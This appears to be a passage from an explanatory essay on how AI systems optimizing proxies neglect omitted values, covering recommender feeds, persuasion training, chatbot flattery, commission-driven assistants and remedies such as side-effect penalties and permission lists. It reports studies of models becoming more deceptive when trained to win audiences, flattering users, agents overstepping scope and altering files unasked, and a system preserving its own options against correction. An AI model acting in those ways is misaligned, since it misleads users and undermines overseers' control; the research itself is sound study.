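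The two sides are closer on policy than on growth, since taxes on environmental damage are a standard economic remedy and a strict cap on emissions would hold at any growth rate. They differ more on whether governments that depend on growth would ever adopt a strict enough cap. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the world already has the technology to stop burning fossil fuels and hasn't done so. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, that global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, but that the world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century.

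## Drawing up the account for human attention

Human attention is limited by the hours in the day, so people can't expand its supply as they can expand electricity supply by building power stations. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in a 1971 essay that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in context in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so attention becomes scarcer as information grows. Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (2018) credits Simon with moving the discussion from the supply of information to the attention it uses up.

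When AI makes content easier to produce, the choice of what to show has more effect. Suppose someone reads 100 posts a day. If 1,000 are available, the feed shows the top tenth. If AI raises the supply to 100,000, it shows the top thousandth. If scores follow a bell curve, the average score of the posts shown rises from about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean to about 3.4. This is very good for the reader if the score measures what they value. If it measures only how long they stay, the feed is optimizing a proxy much harder, as in the four-attribute recommender model, where well-being ended up at its minimum.

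Personalization also widens the range of actions a system can take. A newspaper editor chose one front page for everyone and couldn't learn that a particular reader bought more when lonely. A system that writes a separate message for each person and records each response can act on moods, habits and trust that were previously inaccessible.

It can do so without anyone intending it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform's campaign to remind people to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75%. Luo attributes the rise to the recommender learning to supply more of the promoted content after the campaign revealed strong demand for it. The effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended.

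### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. The title refers to Alexander's principle that rivals sacrifice whatever doesn't help them win.

Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. Their instructions were to stay faithful to the source. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 characters who compared two versions of each message, commented on them and chose one.

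One training method, rejection fine-tuning, kept the version that most characters preferred and trained the model to write more like it. The other, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the characters' comments. The trained models then competed against their original versions on new material, while GPT-4o checked the messages for problems. These are the results for text feedback:

| Contest | Model | Win rate against original | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
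|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the election statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Posts encouraging unsafe behavior became slightly more common.

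The paper's abstract makes the bargain look more exact than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. In the run with the 6.3-point gain, deception rose by 5.7%. The election figures combine results from different models. The largest figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, comes from the same run as the 7.5-point gain listed with it, but it is an increase from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. A commenter on Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* complained about the "spurious precision" of such numbers.

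"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. A message counted if it contained any number that wasn't in the source. That included a post that gave a death toll of 80 when the article's figure was at least 78, but would exclude a lie that contained no numbers.

### How far the simulation carries over

The simulated audience couldn't look anything up, return a disappointing product or remember who had misled it. El and Zou therefore asked 38 people to compare product descriptions written by Llama before and after training. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated result. The statistical test overstates the certainty of this result because it treats the choices as independent, although each person made many of them and they covered only 49 products. The comparison also shows only that the training made the pitches more persuasive,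 not that people preferred them because of false claims.

When El and Zou replaced the characters' biographies with simple demographic profiles, the models still learned to win. Misrepresentation rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell by about 6%.

Related experiments also had mixed results. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning produced no statistically clear change in how often a model deceived. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that bidding agents deceived by default, and that explicit permission made them deceive more without winning more.

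So rewarding a model for winning an audience can make it less honest, but how much depends on the audience and the task. El and Zou varied training pressure but used two models of about the same size, so their results don't establish that a more capable model would lose more honesty for the same gain in audience.

### What users say they want

Real feeds offer a better test of whether competition for people's attention harms them. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected posts for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They compared the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for each person with the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed, and asked each person whether they wanted to see more posts like these.

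Users rated the engagement-ranked posts only 0.06 standard deviations higher, when 0.2 is conventionally considered a small effect. They rated the political posts 0.18 lower, and the people who wrote those political posts came across as much angrier, by 0.75. Yet people use the ranked feed more. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

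Ranking by stated preference has its own drawback. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same posts by what each user wanted, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because the new feed dropped posts from the user's political opponents. Hostility toward those opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, so a platform with more posts might do better.

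*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment with 4,965 users of X, formerly Twitter. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, had no significant effect on well-being, and moved political opinions in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the other way didn't move opinions back, probably because people kept following the accounts that the algorithm had introduced. Some of a system's effects on attention may therefore persist after people stop using it.

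The largest of these experiments tested whether a feed can do better on both counts. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. The five alternative rankings they tested favored things like constructive posts or reliable news. Hostility between supporters of opposing parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform has reached the point where it must give up commercial value to gain social value.

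These effects are tiny, and the extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Users' well-being didn't change, and they reported slightly worse experiences overall, so what is good for society can be less enjoyable for users.

The conflict can also shrink over time. When YouTube demoted sensational videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. When Facebook removed some quality rules for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. Cunningham and colleagues say companies typically judge changes by two-week tests. A company that does so could easily conclude that a quality improvement reduces use when it would increase use in the long run.

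### Drawing the ellipse

A platform can estimate how much conflict it faces before it changes anything. Cunningham (2023), in *Thinking About Tradeoffs?*, describes a method that starts with two predictions for every post. Here they can be engagement and benefit, where benefit is how highly the user would rate the post in a survey. The platform ranks posts by

score = engagement + w × benefit,

where w is the weight it gives to benefit. If the predictions are accurate on average and follow a joint bell curve, the best attainable combinations form part of an ellipse. Its shape depends on the correlation between the two predictions, ρ. If both vary equally and the highest possible engagement is 1, then

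engagement = (1 + wρ) / √(1 + w² + 2wρ)

benefit = (w + ρ) / √(1 + w² + 2wρ).

A benefit of zero is what the user would get from posts picked at random. Each cell in the table gives engagement first and benefit second.

| Correlation (ρ) | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.00, 0.80 | 0.99, 0.87 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 1.00, 0.20 | 0.97, 0.42 | 0.77, 0.77 |
| −0.3 | 1.00, −0.30 | 0.97, −0.05 | 0.59, 0.59 |

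When the correlation is high, the choice of weight hardly matters, because the same posts do well on both measures. When it is negative, a feed that maximizes engagement is worse for the user than a random one. The correlation may be negative for news. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that the feeds young adults built for themselves resembled an engagement-maximizing feed less than random feeds did.

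Suppose a platform finds a correlation of 0.2 between engagement and benefit, and its current feed scores 0.90 for engagement and 0.20 for benefit. Giving benefit a weight of 0.25 would raise the scores to 0.97 and 0.42, so the platform has slack and can improve both. If its feed already scores 1.00 and 0.20, it has no slack, but the frontier is so flat there that giving up 3% of engagement would more than double the benefit.

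There is some evidence that real platforms can raise satisfaction without losing watch time. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a seven-day test in which a short-video platform added predicted survey answers to its ranking. Both measures rose, though a week is too short to rule out a novelty effect.

The same formulas show what a more capable system might do. Suppose the correlation is 0.2, the weight is 1, and a new model doubles the spread of the engagement predictions because it better identifies which posts will hold people's attention. If the benefit predictions don't improve, engagement rises from 0.77 to 1.83 and benefit falls from 0.77 to 0.58, even with the same weight. If both predictions improve equally, both totals double. Platforms have far more data on clicks than on survey answers, and one told Cunningham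 and colleagues that its predictions of those answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real ones. Without intervention, progress in AI may therefore favor engagement over benefit.

To use the method, a platform should survey people about randomly chosen posts, because the posts it normally shows were already selected for engagement. The ellipse also treats people's tastes as fixed, so it would not have predicted the sleep reminder's effect.

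### Chatbots that people like too much

Asking people what they prefer is less reliable when the product is a conversation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering model weakened people's prosocial intentions, such as willingness to make up after a quarrel. Yet participants rated the flattering answers 9% higher in quality, according to the paper's 2025 preprint.

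A developer that trained a chatbot on such ratings would reward flattery, even if it sold no advertising and wanted to please its users. This problem is worse than the one with feeds, where a survey can at least show that people dislike what they click on.

Evidence on longer use is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters, and followed up about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. But only 439 people answered the second survey, and people who are becoming lonelier may turn to chatbots more. A randomized study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), found that emotional conversations with AI raised people's interest in future AI companionship by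 7.5 percentage points compared with political ones. That supports the worry about habits, but greater interest in AI companionship isn't evidence that it harms people.

### Assistants that save attention

The same abilities can work in the user's favor. An assistant that knows what someone cares about could read the 100,000 posts and pass on the ten that matter. Existing controls do this badly, mostly because few people use them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document on a setting that hides like counts. Only 0.72% of people turned it on themselves, but when it was on by default, 35% left it on. They suggest that AI could let people describe what they want in plain language, but note that people who don't change a setting may not write a description either.

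Early versions have had modest results. *Bonsai* (2025) builds feeds from users' written intentions. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) built feeds from interviews about what people wanted. Overall, people liked these feeds no better than feeds from manual settings, though they had stronger reactions to them, both positive and negative. *Compass* (2026) adjusts a video feed to what its user wants to see more of or avoid, but its field study had only 15 participants.

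Better evidence comes from work. The clinicians whose software drafted their notes reported that they could give patients more attention. A summarizer could bring a similar gain. Someone who spends two minutes on each of 60 daily messages would save 86 minutes a day if an assistant provided summaries that took ten minutes to read and picked out twelve messages to read in full. As with reviewers' time, the saving is real only if the other 48 messages didn't need a person's attention. There is even less evidence for assistants that negotiate on a user's behalf.

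How much a user gains from an assistant depends a lot on who pays the assistant's owner. Suppose a traveler could find a hotel on his own that is worth $15 more to him than its price. His assistant finds two others. One is worth $50 more than its price and pays no commission, while the other is worth $20 more and pays the assistant's owner $25. An assistant that serves the traveler picks the first, which leaves him $35 better off than if he had searched alone. One that serves its owner's income picks the second, which still leaves him $5 better off.

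A better assistant searches more widely. It finds one hotel that is worth $60 more to the traveler than its price and pays no commission, and another that is worth $16 more than its price and pays a $40 commission. The traveler now gains $60 if the assistant serves him but only $16 if it serves its owner. The same increase in capability has helped him in the first case and hurt him in the second.

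El and Zou expect that if AI assistants do the buying, sellers will train their models to persuade the assistants instead of the people. An assistant that is loyal to its user but easily fooled would then be little better than a disloyal one.

The traveler could get $15 by searching for himself, so the assistant must offer him at least that much. This protects him only while he still knows how to search and occasionally compares the results. If he trusts the assistant too much to check, its owner can have it recommend a hotel worth only $5 more than its price and collect a larger commission.

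## Keeping the gains while protecting what the objective omits

The traveler is protected only as long as he keeps doing his own searches. Designers and regulators can protect the values an objective omits more deliberately by holding those values fixed, continuing to revise the objective, penalizing or capping particular losses, or asking the system for less than it could achieve.

### Holding omitted values fixed

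In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, holding the omitted attributes fixed removes the problem. Suppose the system can change only the attributes that its proxy rewards, and the proxy values those attributes as people would if everything else stayed at its current level. The proxy score then equals true utility in every state the system can reach, so raising the score also raises utility.

The invented example with p, k and m gives an idea of what this is worth. It starts at p = 3, k = 4 and m = 8, for a total of 15. R is 10, and the system can turn each unit of m into half a unit of p. If k and m can't change, the system raises p to about 9.2 and the total to 21.2, close to the best possible 22.1. The total falls slightly short because fixing k also prevents it from rising.

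Now suppose the designers list k but forget m. The system converts all of m and ends at about (13.2, 4, 0), for a total of 17.2. That one omission loses 4 units. A list is easier to write than a complete objective because it needs no exchange rates, but it still has to name everything at risk. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a system leave a large set of unidentified attributes unchanged.

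### Penalties that need no list

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to discourage side effects in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start with two household tasks. A robot crossing a room can save a little time by walking into a vase, while a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would save the vase but rule out the omelette, so they subtract a penalty instead:

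total reward = task reward − β × average loss of reachability.

A state is reachable if the robot could still bring it about, and more reachable the faster it could do so. The method compares each possible state's reachability now with its reachability from a baseline, such as a world in which the robot had done nothing, and averages the reductions. Suppose that breaking either the vase or the eggs puts 60 of 100 possible states out of reach, and β is 5. The penalty is 5 × 0.6 = 3 in both cases. A shortcut worth 1 doesn't justify breaking the vase, but an omelette worth 10 justifies breaking the eggs.

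Choosing the baseline is difficult. If it is the world as the robot first found it, a robot in a sushi restaurant has a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer eats it, because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the robot.

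Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that step, and then projecting the effects forward. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that this method misses. A robot opens the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to close the door. The newer method rewards the robot for staying able to complete possible future tasks, such as putting flowers in the vase. It counts only tasks that would also have been possible if the robot had done nothing from the start.

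*Attainable utility preservation* is a related method that penalizes an action for changing how well the system could pursue other goals. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The agent's reward ignored the green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed them. The penalty used just one extra goal, generated randomly. In one task, the agent with the penalty earned 111% of the reward that an ordinary agent did and caused 39% of the side effects. In another, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. When the penalty was too heavy, the agent stopped moving.

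These penalties mostly prevent losses that the system can't undo. A hospital scheduler that cancels today's breaks can still offer breaks tomorrow, so it loses few options and receives only a small penalty. It could cancel breaks every day this way. The penalties would probably protect staff rest much less well than m, which is gone once the system converts it.

### Agents that exceed the request

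Side effects are now a practical problem because language-model agents can delete files and send messages. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a script that adds one file's contents to another and can safely run more than once. The agent's script emptied the first file after copying it, so that a second run would have nothing to add. The script passed the user's test, but the user had never asked it to change the first file.

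Leading agents completed 95% of the benchmark's tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm in question. Chen and colleagues had selected tasks on which weaker agents caused such harm, so these figures don't apply to ordinary work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports results for 11 models on office tasks, which were also designed around likely mistakes. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% when a request was ambiguous, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails fitted the description, even though the models had instructions to ask.

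This work suggests that people can list what an agent may change and put everything else off limits, instead of listing what it must leave alone. A permission list can protect values that nobody has named, but it fails if the agent ignores it or if a permitted action has unforeseen effects.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tended to make the opposite assumption, that "actions are allowed unless they are explicitly and unambiguously prohibited", according to a company finding quoted in *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026). The model's rate of destructive behavior in internal simulations was 0.019%, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5.

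Stating clearly what an AI may touch can help keep it from overstepping. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the coding tool Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, on two versions of 76 tasks. The tool never overstepped when the request spelled out what it could touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of tasks when the request didn't. The researchers had chosen those tasks by hand, and the difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points when they varied the tasks at random.

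The software around a model also affects how often it oversteps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of tasks in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, a tool that asks before continuing. These figures leave out OpenHands runs that timed out. Models tested in both tools completed slightly more tasks in OpenHands than in Claude Code.

Developers can also train models to avoid particular side effects. OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to destroy data when they encountered a user's edits. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. OpenAI reports that in a later test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its intended scope 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. More capable models can therefore cause fewer side effects. But such training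 may protect only what the developer thought to include, much as Beigi and colleagues' models moved to a third loophole after the researchers closed two.

### Revising the objective

Designers who can't foresee every problem can correct the objective as problems appear. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive model, people inspect the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off.

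Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch the system off immediately, because before the first inspection it might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning it reduces omitted attributes only to free resources for rewarded ones. If people always reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity, the extra utility per unit of resources, then any sufficiently small change that raises the proxy also raises true utility. After each small change, people can recalculate the sensitivities and choose a new proxy.

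The guarantee holds only within some distance of the last inspection. If the system changes the world at a speed of at most v and people inspect it every δ days, v × δ must not exceed that distance.

The quarter circle with R at 10 shows why speed matters. If we leave m aside and the system starts at (6, 8), the total is 14. There is less p than k, so p has the higher sensitivity and people reward it. As p rises, the total peaks at 14.1 when p and k are equal, returns to 14 at (8, 6) and keeps falling. If p rises by 0.5 a week and people inspect every two weeks, they find p at 7 at the first inspection and can stop the system almost exactly at the best point. A system five times as fast reaches (10, 0) before that inspection, and the total drops to 10. People would have to inspect it every 2.8 days to catch it at the same point.

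Greater capability therefore strains this remedy even if the system's objective is no worse. A company can delay an agent's effects so that people's decisions keep pace. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a coding agent whose commands take effect only after approval, with snapshots for restoring an earlier state. This slows changes to the workspace but still lets the agent work quickly. The design relies on the approver to recognize harm, and waiting for approval uses up some of the time the agent saves.

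AI reviewers might speed up approval, but they seem to be weak at identifying bad side effects. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested AI judges on long computer tasks. The best judge correctly labeled only 24.1% of bad side effects, compared with 77.7% of critical mistakes and 72.9% of misunderstandings. Some judges may have noticed a side effect but classified it as another kind of mistake, so the side-effect figure may understate how many they caught.

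People must also remain able to change the objective. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) study a system that will learn its true objective later. They prove that its best policy balances reward now against its ability to pursue whatever that objective turns out to be. This gives a reason to penalize the loss of options, and to give options more weight if a correction is likely to come soon. But Turner and his colleagues warn that a system that preserves its *own* options may prevent people from correcting it. Designers need to protect people's options, which may differ from the system's.

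Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine revision with holding values fixed. After each inspection, the system may trade only the attribute with the highest sensitivity against the one with the lowest, with everything else held constant. Under their assumptions, repeating this leads to the best possible state, which neither remedy guarantees alone. The combined method requires people to know the sensitivity of every attribute, which is harder than listing the attributes.

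### Setting a price or a floor

People who know which value is at risk can protect it directly. In the earlier case, m starts at 8 and the system can trade each unit of m for half a unit of p. A floor of 8 on m stops the trade. So does a penalty of more than half a unit of p for each unit of m traded, because the system would lose more from the penalty than it gained from the trade. With either protection, when R rises from 10 to 14, the system raises p from 10 to 14 and the total from 18 to 22. Without protection, the total at R = 14 is only 18, because the system trades away all of m.

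Floors and charges fail in different ways when the exchange rate changes. The table shows the total at R = 10, assuming the charge lowers the system's score but does not use up any p.

| p gained per unit of m | No protection | Floor of 8 | Charge of 0.6 | Charge of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 16.4 | 18 | 16.4 | 18 |
| 2 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 26 |

A charge of 0.6 works at first, but a system that learns to get 0.8 from each unit of m will pay it and use up all of m. The floor still holds, but it also blocks the trade at a rate of 2, which people who value p and m equally would welcome. A charge of 1 gives the best total of these options in every row because it matches what those people lose with each unit of m. A regulator can set this charge without knowing what the system can do with m, but has to know what m is worth to people.

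The last few units of something often matter more than the rest. In that case, a regulator could set a floor at the amount people can't do without and charge for anything used above it, much as a grid limit can accompany a carbon price. In the table, k has neither a price nor a floor, so it still falls to zero everywhere.

A designer who doesn't know the right charge can let it adjust. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents. Several weaker models score each action the agent could take, and the penalty depends on how far those scores differ from the scores of a cautious default action. The weight of the penalty, λ, changes after every step:

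new λ = old λ + η × (observed harm − target),

where η sets how quickly it adjusts. The penalty becomes heavier after a harmful action and slightly lighter after a harmless one.

In a text adventure game, the agent's rate of ethical violations was 21.5% without the penalty. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the agent earned about the same reward. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2%, but the average reward dropped from 54 to 39.5. Evidently, the agent could protect the omitted values to some extent with little loss of reward, but protecting them further reduced its reward substantially.

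The method controls an average, so Overman and Bayati consider it less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. It also needs someone to define and detect the harm. It can find the right weight, λ, for a known problem, but λ never rises in response to a loss that no one has recognized.

### Asking for less than the maximum

A system that satisfices aims for a set amount and can stop when it gets there. On the quarter circle with R at 10, a target of 9 for p gives up one unit of p and leaves room for 4.4 units of k, while maximizing p leaves room for none. If R grows to 20 and the target stays at 9, there is room for 17.9 units of k, because none of the growth is needed to meet the target.

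At R = 20, stopping at p = 9 gives up more than half of the 20 that the system could have reached. People may not want to settle for that if p measures progress against cancer. A target of 90% of the maximum would raise p to 18 but leave room for only 8.7 of k.

A target also allows for k but doesn't protect it. A system that needs 9 of p has no reason to prefer (9, 4.4) to (9, 0), and it could reach 9 partly by converting m. The result depends on how the system chooses among plans that meet the target. Favoring the plan with the fewest side effects would help, but that would require one of the penalties described earlier.

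A target also doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection about successors, because the system could reach at least 9 by building another system that maximizes p. A permission list that excluded starting other AI systems would address the problem more directly, at least while the system followed the list.

Competition may also raise targets. In MIRI's essay about the Sun, Yudkowsky argues that if one developer stopped building more driven systems, a competitor would continue. He instead proposes an international treaty to shut down superintelligence development everywhere.

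This argument is persuasive for open-ended work such as drug discovery, where there is nearly always more to gain, but weaker for jobs with a natural end, such as payroll. Once everyone has been paid correctly and on time, a maximizer has little more to offer. Where competition does push targets upward, a developer that sets lower ones may need rules that also bind its rivals.

### Protecting a value nobody has named

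Suppose that nobody had thought of m when the system gained the ability to convert it. The remedies would then give very different results.

| Remedy | What happens to m |
|---|---|
| List of values to hold fixed | The system converts it |
| List of permitted actions | It survives until someone permits the conversion |
| General penalty on side effects | It survives if the penalty registers the loss and outweighs the gain in p |
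| Revising the objective | The system converts it until someone notices |
| Price or floor on named values | The system converts it |
| Target below the maximum | It may survive, depending on how the system reaches the target |

Whether revising the objective helps depends heavily on how fast the system acts. Suppose there are eight units of m. If the system converts one unit a week and people notice after three weeks, they can save the other five. If it converts five a week, all eight are gone before people notice, and a better objective can't bring them back.

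Only a permission list or a general penalty can reliably work before anyone knows what is at stake, and even these have gaps. A permitted action might consume m as a side effect. A general penalty might miss m if the system's model of the world doesn't include it, which could easily happen with something like trust between colleagues. Both may also block trades that people would welcome.

It therefore makes sense to introduce a new capability under broad restrictions and narrow them as people learn what it affects. In the example, a permission list would at first block the conversion, along with everything else nobody had approved. When the system asked to convert m, people would have a reason to work out what m was worth to them. They could then replace the ban with a charge of 1, which would still prevent the conversion at a rate of one half but allow it at a rate of 2.
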